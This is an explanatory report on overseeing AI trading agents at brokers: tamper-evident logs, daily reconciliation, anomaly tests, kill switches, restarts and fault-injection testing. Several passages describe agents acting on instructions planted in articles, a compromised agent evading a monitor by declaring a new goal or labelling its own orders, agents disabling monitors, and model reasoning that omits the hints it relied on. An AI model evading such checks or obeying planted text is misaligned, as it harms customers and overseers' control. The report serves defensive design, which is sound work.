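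The last row's costs come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, who published one hash for every 100 events. Using assumed fees, they projected that 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, publishing one hash per trading day for 60 days would cost the example account about $413 on the main network and 14 cents on the cheaper one.

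Logging speed is rarely an obstacle. In one prototype, recording an event took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes. Signing the message to the blockchain took much longer, but a broker can do that in the background.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worth using when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral witness. A broker and its customer can agree on one when the customer opens the account, so an independently witnessed log is probably the best choice for most trading accounts. It may also carry more legal weight in the European Union, where, *Mandato* notes, timestamps from a provider with official "qualified" status have a legal presumption of integrity. None of these witnesses keeps the receipts, so if the broker loses them and has no backup, the hash proves only that a log once existed.

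### Retention and clock rules

SEC Rule 17a-4 already requires American brokers to keep many of the underlying records. They must keep records of purchases and sales for six years, and records of orders and business communications for three. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, also requires them to keep powers of attorney and other evidence that a customer has given someone discretion over an account for three years. A signed authorisation record held by the broker would probably count as such evidence. The rule applies to brokers and dealers, so a customer or an agent's developer has no duty under it.

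A broker that keeps these records electronically can use either write-once storage or a system with a complete, timestamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must allow the original to be recreated. Before 2023, electronic records had to be in write-once form, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Rule Amendments* (2023).

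The audit-trail option doesn't require hashes or an outside witness, so it isn't equivalent to a tamper-evident log. A broker's own database can satisfy it, and a reviewer then has to trust that nobody tampered with the trail. The trail can also leave out detail that matters for agents. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that it has to cover the required daily record of trades but not each update to that record during the day. A risk-budget log that records every $150 reservation therefore goes well beyond what the rule requires.

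When a reviewer compares records from different firms, differences between the firms' clocks can make events appear out of order. Suppose the customer approves the $8,000 sale at 10:32:05.2 and the venue matches it at 10:32:05.9. If the broker's clock runs one second fast, the receipt puts the approval at 10:32:06.2, and the sale appears to have gone ahead before the customer approved it. A hash chain can't resolve this because it only fixes the order of entries within one log.

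European Union law limits clock errors for trading venues and their members. Under RTS 25, a venue's clock had to stay within one millisecond of Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time, or within 100 microseconds if its system handled orders in a millisecond or less. Voice trading and systems that needed human intervention had a limit of one second, according to a fact sheet from NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* reports that Regulation 2025/1155 repealed RTS 25 from 2 March 2026, so firms should take their current limits from the new regulation. A retail customer's agent has no duty of its own to keep accurate time, which is another reason to rely on the broker's and the venue's times.

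### What to keep of the agent's reasoning

The receipt shows that the agent bought a bond fund but not what led it to do so. To investigate that, a reviewer needs everything that went into the model and everything that came out:

- the customer's instructions and any standing instructions from the developer
- the full text of each article or web page the agent read, since the page may change or disappear
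- each tool call, meaning a request the agent sent to other software, and the reply
- the model version and its settings
- the model's final output, including the proposed order

Designers disagree about whether to record the model's written reasoning, the notes that many models produce before they answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can expose private or proprietary information, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes keeping it in a "decision journal" along with the inputs and the rules that applied.

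Where the contract allows it, the model's reasoning seems worth keeping, encrypted and labelled as the model's own statement. It can give an investigator a lead, such as a mention of an instruction that turns out to have been planted on a web page. But it doesn't prove why the agent traded. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model often relied on hints planted in the questions, but its written reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

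Readers also tend to give such statements too much credit. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine agents' records and identify which evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. All three overstated the share of such evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An AI reviewer that summarises a disputed trade could therefore present the agent's own account as fact. If the agent says it sold because volatility was rising, the reviewer should look for the request that returned a volatility figure, since the explanation has no support without one.

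Running the model again won't settle the question either. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to a sale on one run and no trade on the next. Turning off the randomness helps but may not be enough, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change a word and everything after it. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the trade, and a rerun that fetches today's news and prices gives the model different inputs.

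Gong describes EigenAI, a system designed to make a model's outputs exactly reproducible, so that another party can rerun the model and challenge a false claim about what it produced. A rerun would show that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded order, but not which inputs mattered or whether the trade was sensible. An ordinary model can give different outputs for the same inputs, so a reviewer can run it many times on the saved inputs to see whether a bad sale was typical of the agent (9 runs out of 10, say) or partly bad luck (1 out of 10).

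### Reconciling the log with the broker every day

Because a log can verify perfectly and still have entries missing, someone has to compare it with a record from another source. Zhao recommends doing this in both directions: looking for a receipt for every trade, and for a trade behind every receipt that reports one. At the end of a day in the example account, the comparison might look like this:

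| Order | Broker's trade record | Receipt log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | Bought 100 shares of the bond fund | Bought 100 shares | Match |
| 212 | Sold 120 shares of the emerging-markets fund | Sold 200 shares | Receipt overstates the sale |
| 213 | Sold $4,900 of an energy fund | Nothing | Receipt missing |
| 214 | Nothing | Bought $3,000 of a health-care fund | Trade never happened, or the broker's record is incomplete |

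Order 213 doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved. The customer may have made the sale by hand, the log may have failed, or the agent may have used a connection that writes no receipts. Zhao describes a similar case, in which a gateway shows four emails but the agent's signed log shows only three. Zhao leaves the case open because people share the agent's account and nobody can tell who sent the fourth email. A separate login for the agent would usually show whether the agent or a person acted.

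Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on coding agents by keeping a second ledger outside the agent's software and checking it against the software's own record. The comparison flagged 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In trading, a second record already exists because the broker needs one to settle the trades.

The second record has to be independent of the party being checked. The broker's trade list is a good check on the agent, but if the broker produced both the list and the receipts, comparing them is a weak check on the broker. The broker's auditor would need records from the venue or the clearing house. Customers can keep their own copies of the receipts and compare them with their statements.

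A list of trades also misses assets that leave without a trade, as Lobstar Wilde's tokens did, so the reconciliation should include holdings and cash. If the account began the day with 500 shares of a fund, bought 100 and sold none, it should end with 600, and any other number needs an explanation such as a transfer. To cover refused orders, the broker should number every request it receives, so that a jump from receipt 214 to 216 reveals a missing entry.

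Reconciliation can also test broader claims, such as "the customer approved every order above $5,000 in December". A single $8,000 sale without an approval disproves this, provided the approval log is complete. Confirming it requires an independent list of all December's orders and an approval for each one above $5,000. If the broker has lost an hour of its approval log, Zhao would call any sale from that hour undecidable rather than a breach, and would record the lost hour as a separate failure.

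## Detecting abnormal behaviour and stopping the agent

Receipts and daily reconciliation reveal a problem only after it has happened. An agent that starts misbehaving at 10:00 can place dozens of orders before anyone compares the records that evening. The broker also needs software that monitors the account during the day and can stop the agent without waiting for a person. That software can fail by missing a problem, by stopping an agent that was working properly, or by stopping an agent in a way that adds to the loss.

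### Four conditions with similar symptoms

Suppose the example agent, which usually places about one order an hour, places twelve between 10:00 and 11:00. A lost confirmation may have put its software into a loop. Someone may have planted an instruction in an article the agent read. Or the market may be falling, and the agent is reducing risk as the customer asked. The best response depends on the cause, which can't be determined from the number of orders alone.

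| Condition | Typical signals | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| A broken limit | The day's loss passes $2,000; a fund that isn't on the list appears in the account | Block purchases at once |
| A technical fault | Prices with old timestamps; identical orders seconds apart; a run of rejected orders; holdings that don't match the broker's records | Block all new orders until the records agree |
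| Behaviour unlike the agent's past | More or larger orders than usual; trades it reverses within minutes; new sources of information | Hold every order for the customer's approval |
| An abnormal market | Wide gaps between buying and selling prices; halted securities; sharp moves in funds the agent hasn't traded | Pause purchases or reduce order sizes |

It makes sense to check for faults in the data first, because the other signals depend on it. Suppose the account holds $8,000 of the emerging-markets fund and the price feed briefly shows $4 a share instead of $40. The account appears to have lost $7,200, far more than the daily limit, although the real price hasn't changed. A rule that only blocks purchases would do little harm here, but a rule that sells everything would liquidate the account because of a misplaced decimal point. The software should compare the price with a second source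 before it does anything irreversible.

An abnormal market is the one condition in which the agent may be blameless. The broker can limit it for an hour and then let it continue, whereas an agent that has started to behave strangely needs an explanation first. (Whether exchanges should halt a whole market when many agents sell together is a separate question.)

### Fixed thresholds and the cumulative-sum test

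The simplest test is a fixed threshold, such as the example account's cap of 40 orders a day. It is easy to explain and gives the same result every time. But it has to be high enough for the busiest legitimate day, so an agent can behave very differently from usual without reaching it. At four orders an hour, the agent would place 26 orders in a session of six and a half hours, which is below the cap.

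The cumulative-sum test, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice machines drifting out of adjustment, adds up small excesses until they become large:

S = max(0, previous S + observed − expected − allowance)

S starts at zero. The allowance is the excess that the test forgives in each period, and the maximum prevents quiet hours from building up credit that the agent could use later. Suppose the broker expects one order an hour, sets the allowance at one and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. An agent that places four orders an hour then adds 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 to S each hour:

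| Hour | Orders in the hour | S at the end | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 (alarm) | 12 |

The test catches the agent in the third hour, after 12 orders. The agent can trade up to $5,000 per order without approval, which means those orders could total $60,000. That is a lot to let through in a $100,000 account, so the test can supplement the loss limits but can't replace them.

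The same settings work well for short bursts. If the agent places five orders in one hour and none in the next two, S rises to 3, falls to 1 and returns to zero. If it places eight in one hour, S reaches 6 immediately. A steady two orders an hour never raises S, because the allowance cancels out the extra order. The broker would have to leave such an increase undetected or choose a smaller allowance.

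A lower alarm level catches problems sooner but produces more false alarms. If a normal agent's orders arrive at random, averaging one an hour, a level of 5 produces a false alarm about once in 6,700 trading hours, or roughly four years of sessions. Lowering the level to 3 would catch the faster agent after two hours and eight orders, but false alarms would come about once in 540 hours, or every four months.

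Real orders don't arrive at random, however. If a customer asks the agent to rebalance the account, it may place eight orders in ten minutes, which is enough to trigger the alarm on an ordinary day. The broker can reduce these false alarms by counting a rebalancing as one decision, but only if the customer requested it through the broker's own app. If the agent could label its own orders as a rebalancing, it could easily evade the test.

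### How quickly false alarms add up

A test that is wrong only one time in a thousand sounds reliable. But monitoring software repeats its tests all day, and the errors accumulate:

Expected false stops = number of tests × error rate

A session on an American exchange lasts 390 minutes. With one independent test a minute and an error rate of 0.1%, the broker should expect about 0.4 false stops a session, and the chance of at least one is about 32%. For a crypto agent that trades around the clock, the broker should expect about 1.4 false stops over the 1,440 minutes of a day. Running four such tests each minute, one for each condition, would multiply the expected number of false stops by four.

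This problem is worse because real failures are rare. If an agent goes seriously wrong on one trading day a year and the test always catches it, the same test would also produce about 98 false stops over 252 sessions, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. After finding nothing wrong fifty times, a customer is unlikely to investigate the next alarm carefully.

Limiting false stops to one a year would require an error rate of about one in 98,000, which usually means the test misses more real problems. Requiring two alarms in a row is an alternative, but it helps much less than it would if the tests were independent, because consecutive minutes have a lot in common. With independent tests, a 0.1% error rate would fall to one in a million for any given pair of minutes. In practice, a news report that makes the agent look unusual at 10:05 will probably make it look unusual at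 10:06 too.

A better approach is to make the response depend on how certain the alarm is. Once the prices are confirmed, simple arithmetic shows whether the agent has breached the $2,000 limit, so a breach can stop purchases automatically. An unusual pattern is only grounds for suspicion, so the system can send the next few orders to the customer for approval, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

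### Comparing an agent with its own past

The cumulative sum above tracks only an agent's order count, which can stay the same while other behaviour changes. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) describe a monitoring design that covers more of an agent's behaviour. Most of them worked in the model risk department of Barclays, a British bank, though the views in the paper are their own. MI9 records three types of event: the agent's internal steps (such as setting a goal or reading its memory), its actions (such as calling a tool), and its exchanges with people or other agents.

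For each goal, MI9 builds a baseline of how often the agent does each thing, and then measures how far recent behaviour has moved from it. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the old mix of events, Q the new one and M the average of the two, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ p × log₂(p / m)

The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that 80% of the example agent's actions are normally price requests, 15% are news searches and 5% are orders. If orders rise to 7% and price requests fall to 78%, the divergence is about 0.001. If orders rise to 40%, while price requests fall to 50% and news searches to 10%, it is about 0.14. For measurements such as response times, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to rank higher or lower.

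MI9 ties baselines to goals because a customer who switches from growth to safety should expect different trades. A compromised agent could exploit this by announcing a new goal to explain its new behaviour, so MI9 accepts a new baseline only if the declared goal fits the agent's behaviour and the outside context. For an agent without a history, MI9 uses a baseline from agents with similar goals, or starts with cautious thresholds and relaxes them as it collects data.

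Gradual changes in behaviour are harder to detect. MI9 compares behaviour over a moving window with thresholds based on past variation, so the baseline could shift as the agent changes. Orders that grow by 2% a week would be 29% larger after the 90 days in the example record, though no week would look unusual compared with the one before. Keeping a second, fixed baseline from the agent's first month would reveal this growth.

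MI9 responds to abnormal behaviour in four steps. It can watch the agent more closely and add human checkpoints, let it finish its current task but make no new plans, withdraw some of its tools, or move it to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but fake answers. In a sample policy for a bank's trading agent, straying more than two standard deviations from the strategy leads to closer monitoring, trying to trade an unauthorised instrument leads to restrictions, and holding a position above 150% of its limit leads to isolation.

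Those thresholds would need changing for the example account. If the measurements follow a bell curve, nearly 5% of normal readings lie more than two standard deviations from the average. Testing once a minute would therefore produce about 18 alerts a session, which is tolerable if they are only logged but not if they are sent to the customer. Waiting for 150% of a limit is also late, since the account would by then hold $30,000 in a fund capped at $20,000. The pre-trade check should have refused the purchase long before, so a holding of that size would suggest that the check had failed.

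Across 1,033 invented scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only about 58% of attempted violations while they were happening. Two setups built from existing monitoring tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%, and blocked about 12% and 2%. The blocking rate matters more in trading, because detecting an order after it has executed doesn't recover the money.

The tests are also weak evidence about false alarms on a live account. One of Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, another simulated the logs and a Gemini model scored the results, so no real agent or market was involved. The reported false positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of MI9's claimed detections that were false alarms. A broker would instead need to know how many false alarms occur per day of normal trading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs testing in live systems and against attackers,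 and that it can observe less of an agent behind an opaque interface. Retail brokers are usually in that position when dealing with a customer's outside agent.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's 45 minutes of erroneous trading show why warnings need to be linked to a way of stopping trading. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to old code in a router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

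Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

| Time | What happened |
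|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody reviews the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system starts sending e-mails that mention the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers work correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activates Power Peg, which keeps sending orders because it can't tell that they are complete. |
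| Around the open | Senior staff see a large position building up in an internal account. |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which activates Power Peg there too. |
| About 45 minutes after the open | The orders stop. |

The SEC's order doesn't give exact times for the steps between the open and the end. By the end, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

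The e-mails were the earliest chance to prevent this. About one arrived every minute for an hour and a half, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares offered a much clearer signal. It had a $2 million position limit, which the positions would have passed in about a second if they had grown at a steady pace, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Knight's main monitoring screen relied on people watching it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

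A simpler check, comparing the orders the router received with those it sent out, might have worked better than any of these. The router received 212 orders and sent out millions, and according to the SEC, Knight had no adequate control for comparing them. The same check suits an AI agent, whose executed trades should never exceed the orders that the broker approved.

Knight's trading also disturbed the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. A monitor that checked only prices might have flagged the market as abnormal without identifying Knight as the cause. A $100,000 account is unlikely to move the prices of popular ETFs, but it could move the price of a thinly traded crypto token.

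Knight already had the right kind of control in another part of the business, where certain strategies of one trading group shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally generated quotes from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the agency's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

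### The stages of a stop

Knight's staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it traded. A broker can avoid this by deciding the stages of a stop in advance:

| Stage | What the broker does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new orders | Refuses everything the agent sends | Orders already at a venue can fill |
| 2. Cancel waiting orders | Asks each venue to cancel and waits for confirmation | An order may fill before the request arrives |
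| 3. Allow only trades that reduce positions | Accepts sales no larger than the current holding | A sale may remove a hedge |
| 4. Close positions | Sells the holdings through a fixed routine | The sales may get poor prices |
| 5. Revoke keys | Cancels the agent's credentials and its authorisation | Other copies of the authority may survive |

The first two stages should take seconds and rarely do lasting harm in an account without borrowing. If the alarm was false, the customer misses an hour of trading but can place the cancelled orders again. For most alarms in the example account, the broker could stop after these two stages and ask the customer what to do.

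Stage 3 lets the customer or the broker's staff reduce risk by selling holdings while the agent remains blocked. If the agent is under suspicion, it shouldn't choose these sales, because it could still sell the wrong fund or sell at a bad time. The size check must count pending sales. If the account holds 200 shares and a sale of 150 is pending, selling another 100 would leave the account owing 50 shares.

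The order of the stages can change. If a thief has copied the agent's key, the broker should revoke it immediately, before deciding what to do with the positions. The broker must therefore be able to cancel orders and sell positions without the agent's credentials, or revoking them would leave nobody able to manage the account.

### When closing is worse than freezing

When a kill switch sells everything, the sale costs the customer money even if the alarm is genuine. Suppose the example account holds $60,000 in funds and, during a panic, buyers offer 2% less than the funds are worth. Selling costs $1,200 for certain. If the customer freezes the account instead and there is a one-in-three chance of a further 3% fall, the average cost is $600. Selling would be cheaper on average only if the chance of that fall were above two in three, although a customer who needs the money next week might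 reasonably pay to remove the risk.

Freezing is also better when the price data are wrong, when the exchange is closed, or when nobody yet knows what the account holds. In the last case, an automatic sale could rely on the same false records that caused the problem. For holdings in twelve diversified funds bought without borrowed money, freezing is a sensible default because a few hours of inaction rarely do much damage.

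Leveraged positions are less safe to leave frozen. In the earlier example of a perpetual future, the agent put up $5,000 to control a $50,000 position. A 10% fall would use up the whole deposit, and the exchange would normally close the position before then. Zhu and Cai point out that perpetual futures also carry funding payments, which traders on one side of the contract regularly make to those on the other. At 0.05% every eight hours, a frozen $50,000 position on the paying side would cost $75 a day. Stopping the agent on such an account should still leave someone able to add margin or close the position in small steps.

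A rule that permits any trade that shrinks a position can increase risk when the account is hedged. Suppose a firm's agent owns $1 million of shares and has sold $1 million of index futures against them. If the market falls 5%, the shares lose $50,000 and the futures gain about the same. The rule would allow the agent to close the futures and keep the shares, and the next 5% fall would then cost the firm $50,000. The rule should measure the risk of the whole account before and after each trade, and the closing routine should reduce both sides together.

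The timing of the stop also matters. An agent that buys the shares first and sells the futures a few seconds later has no hedge in between, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason not to shut down a trading agent abruptly. But letting a suspect agent finish its own plan is risky. A safer design assigns the hedge to fixed code before the purchase begins, so that the broker can block the agent and still complete the futures sale.

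### Transfers that nobody can recall

Stopping an agent that trades on a public blockchain mostly affects later transactions. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, normally no broker or exchange can reverse it, and the owner depends on the recipient to send the assets back. A few companies that issue tokens can freeze them at a particular address, but the owner has to ask quickly and the company has to cooperate.

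There may be a brief chance to stop a transaction before it is confirmed. On Ethereum, for example, the owner can send a replacement transaction with the same sequence number and a higher fee, and the network may process it instead of the original. The owner has to act before the original is confirmed, so this won't work if they are asleep. For large transfers, a delay built into the wallet's own code is more dependable because it gives the monitor time to intervene.

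Revoking keys is also harder with a wallet than with a broker, which can reject an old credential from the next request onwards. A wallet's private key cannot be revoked, so if an agent or a thief holds a copy, the owner has to move the assets to a new wallet. The limited keys described earlier can be revoked, but if the wallet's rules are on the blockchain, this takes a transaction that must wait for confirmation. Agents that trade through automated contracts often give those contracts permission to spend the wallet's tokens. These permissions can remain after the agent has stopped, so the shutdown routine needs a list of them.

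### The kill-switch duty in RTS 6

RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the European kill-switch duty. An investment firm that trades algorithmically must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those of its clients, at any or all venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping all of them.

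This duty covers only the second stage in the table above. Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't close positions the firm already holds, so it would have left Knight's untouched. Other parts of the regulation require firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, a policy on when to use the kill switch, and a way to manage the positions and orders that remain.

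*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that a firm with several trading systems can meet the legal requirement for a kill function with a combination of switches and procedures rather than one button. A single decision must still be enough to withdraw all orders, or any chosen part of them, immediately.

RTS 6 also requires the firm to monitor its algorithms in real time and to generate alerts within five seconds of an event. At Knight's average pace, a faulty router would make about 7,400 trades in those five seconds, which is a good reason to connect at least the loss and position limits directly to the stop.

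An investment firm probably can't avoid these duties by having a person approve each order its AI agent proposes. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that trading is algorithmic if a computer chose the timing, price or quantity, even when a trader authorises the order.

### Who holds the switch

For the example account, the customer and the broker should each be able to stop the agent without the other's agreement. The customer may realise that an instruction was a mistake before any test detects it. The broker can act while the customer is asleep, and its block applies to every order whatever the agent's software does. A stop button in the agent developer's app is a useful extra, but it may fail together with the agent.

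The agent must not be able to switch off the monitor, change its thresholds or dismiss its alarms. Otherwise, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes the agent disable the monitor first. Like the pre-trade check, the monitor should rely on the broker's and the venue's records instead of the agent's reports. The agent can safely be allowed to stop its own trading, as long as it can't restart without a person's approval. Someone who learns how to trigger that stop could use it to keep the agent out of the market, but this is usually only a nuisance if the account doesn't trade with borrowed money.

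Investment firms face a similar conflict with their own staff, since a trader whose strategy is making money has a reason to dismiss an alarm. RTS 6 requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor the algorithm, and the risk function's staff can't report to the trader. When an outside company supplies the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A broker offering agents built on another company's model could reasonably follow the same principle.

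The monitor can fail as well. A common precaution is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends to the order system every few seconds. If three in a row fail to arrive, the order system blocks new purchases until the monitor returns. The order system shouldn't sell anything, because a broken monitor is no evidence that the holdings are dangerous. The heartbeat should also confirm that the monitor has recent data. Knight's screen kept running during the crisis but showed inaccurate reports, and a "still running" message would not have revealed the problem.

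As a backstop, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or the regulator has suspended trading. The broker is the venue's member, so a retail customer would have to reach the broker first. Only regular shutdown drills can show whether all these connections work in an emergency.

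### Who may restart trading

Restarting an agent requires more care than stopping it, because a mistaken restart repeats the original problem. Under RTS 6, a designated member of staff must restart an algorithm that has reached its limit on repeated executions. For the example account, the customer could approve a restart after an unusual pattern. After a technical fault, the broker should approve it too, because the customer can't see whether the broker's records are correct.

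Before trading resumes, someone should identify the cause, confirm that all order cancellations went through, and compare the holdings with the broker's records. They should also check which version of the software will run. Knight's attempt to return to its old code shows that reverting isn't automatically safe. If the repair changes the kill switch or the alarm settings, ESMA considers it good practice for a firm to think about retesting the algorithm. The log should then record who approved the restart, when and why.

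Software that restarts after a crash should come back with trading blocked, or a crash would cancel the stop. A pause caused only by an abnormal market can reasonably end automatically once prices have been calm for a set time, because nobody suspected the agent. The threshold for resuming should be stricter than the threshold for stopping, so that the agent doesn't switch on and off every few minutes. For example, if a 3% gap between buying and selling prices triggers the pause, trading might resume once the gap has stayed below 1% for half an hour.

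The broker also needs to review the test settings when it restarts the agent. If it resets the cumulative sum to zero and the agent still places four orders an hour, the agent can trade for another three hours, and make up to $60,000 of trades, before the next alarm. Starting S at 3 instead would trigger the alarm after two hours and eight orders. The broker could also cut the maximum order from $5,000 to $1,000 for the first day, limiting those eight orders to $8,000 in total.

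## Testing the controls

A broker can test its controls by deliberately causing the problems they should stop, first without real money and later with it. A sensible order, offered here as a suggestion, is to replay past trading days, trade on paper, inject faults, run the agent with a small sum, and then hold regular drills. European and American rules prescribe parts of this plan for some firms. A private customer can carry out only a few of the steps without the broker's help.

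### Replaying past days and trading on paper

In a replay, the broker feeds prices from past trading days into a copy of its own software. When the replay is used to test the controls, a simple script should replace the AI agent. The script can send forbidden orders on demand, while a well-behaved agent might not send one in months. The script also contains no information about how past markets moved, which a language model might have from its training.

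The most useful test orders are just on either side of a limit. In the example account, a $5,000 order should pass without approval, a $5,001 order should wait for the customer's approval, and a $10,001 order should fail. The script should also try a 41st order in one day, a purchase that takes a fund to $20,001, and two simultaneous purchases when the budget has room for only one. It should repeat these tests on every route to the market, because one of Citigroup's hard blocks covered only some routes. The tests should cover quiet days, to measure how often the monitor stops an agent for no reason, and market crashes, to check whether the limits hold when prices move fast.

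Next, the real agent trades on paper. It sees live prices and sends orders, but the broker's software only simulates the trades. Zhu and Cai say this kind of test resists hindsight because nobody yet knows how the market will move. They also say it leaves some matters unsettled, including real fills, operational losses and behaviour with live capital. A simulator might fill a $5,000 purchase instantly at the displayed price, when a real venue would fill $2,000 and leave the rest waiting. The broker should therefore document how its simulator fills orders. Xia and colleagues examined tests of 80 trading systems and found that only 47 came with a description of how orders were assumed to execute.

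### Injecting faults

The broker can run the next tests in the same paper account, causing one fault at a time:

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Stale prices | Freeze the price feed at 11:00 while the real market falls 3% | The broker refuses purchases once its prices are a minute old |
| Duplicate messages | Deliver one fill confirmation twice | Holdings and budget change only once |
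| Lost connection | Cut the link just after a $5,000 purchase goes out | The $150 reservation stays, and the broker doesn't resend the order before checking with the venue |
| Wrong currency | Send a fund's price in pounds, labelled as dollars | The broker refuses the order because a second price source disagrees |
| Misleading news | Plant an article with a false headline or a hidden instruction | No order exceeds a limit, whatever the agent believes |
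| Failed monitor | Stop its heartbeat; in a separate test, keep the heartbeat but freeze its data | The broker blocks purchases in both cases |

A wrong currency is most dangerous when it makes an order look smaller than it is. Suppose a fund's share price is £30, equal to $40, but the feed shows "$30". An order for 160 shares then appears to cost $4,800 and needs no approval, although it really costs $6,400. A price that is too high would mostly cause the broker to refuse good orders.

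The news test should record whether the agent treated the text as true and whether the controls limited the damage. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a position to manage. All three sold the whole position after one fake headline. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cost the American technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

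If the example agent held $18,000 of a fund and acted on such a headline, the broker would refuse a single $18,000 sale but allow four sales of $4,500 without approval. The check would have worked as designed, but the agent would still have sold the customer's whole holding because of a hoax. A tester who records only broken limits would miss this.

Real accidents often combine faults, such as Citigroup's missing price feed and mistyped order. Six faults make 15 pairs, few enough to test them all.

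### Small sums and regular drills

After the fault tests, the customer can give the agent $1,000, with every dollar limit cut to 1% of its final value. The daily loss limit becomes $20, and orders above $50 need approval. Without borrowing, the worst possible loss is $1,000. This stage exposes the agent to conditions the simulator left out, such as partial fills and cancellations that arrive too late.

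Zhu and Cai note that even an audited live record covers only the size and period observed, so the customer should raise the amount in steps, perhaps to $10,000 and then $100,000. The broker should repeat the tests around each limit after every increase, because whoever enters the new numbers may add a zero by mistake. The European Commission's RTS 6 has a similar stage, called controlled deployment. Before an investment firm uses a trading algorithm, it must set limits on orders, positions and the number of instruments and venues.

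Drills continue for as long as the agent trades. Once a month, the customer could press the stop button while an order is waiting, and the broker could test its own stop without warning staff. Some drills should come at inconvenient times, such as a holiday when the person who usually handles shutdowns is away. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, recommend periodically testing agents with significant authority under realistic and adversarial conditions. They would also test whether an agent defers to human approval and resists attempts to expand its authority. Many firms may have few shutdown controls to test. Wang and Saxena cite a survey that found 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

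If somebody switches off a control the day after a monthly drill, the broker may not find out until the next one. The broker can catch this sooner by sending a harmless forbidden order every morning, such as an order for one share of a fund that isn't on the approved list, at a price too low to fill. The log should show that the order was refused because of the fund. If a different reason is recorded, something else may have stopped the order, and the fund check may not be working.

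### Measuring the results

| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible target for the example account |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden orders blocked | Forbidden orders refused ÷ forbidden orders sent | 100% on every route |
| Time from fault to last order | From the start of the fault until a venue accepts the agent's last order | 60 seconds for stale prices, 15 for a dead monitor, 5 after a person presses stop |
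| Exposure left after a stop | Holdings plus purchases that may still fill, with their stressed loss | No unconfirmed orders after one minute |
| False stops | Stops without a fault ÷ days of normal trading | No more than one in 60 trading days |
| Reconstruction | Randomly chosen trades that an outsider can explain from the records ÷ trades chosen | 100%, within a day |

The targets are judgements, and a crypto account with borrowing would need shorter times. The tester should also send permitted orders and count how many the broker wrongly refuses, because a check that refuses every order would have a blocking rate of 100%.

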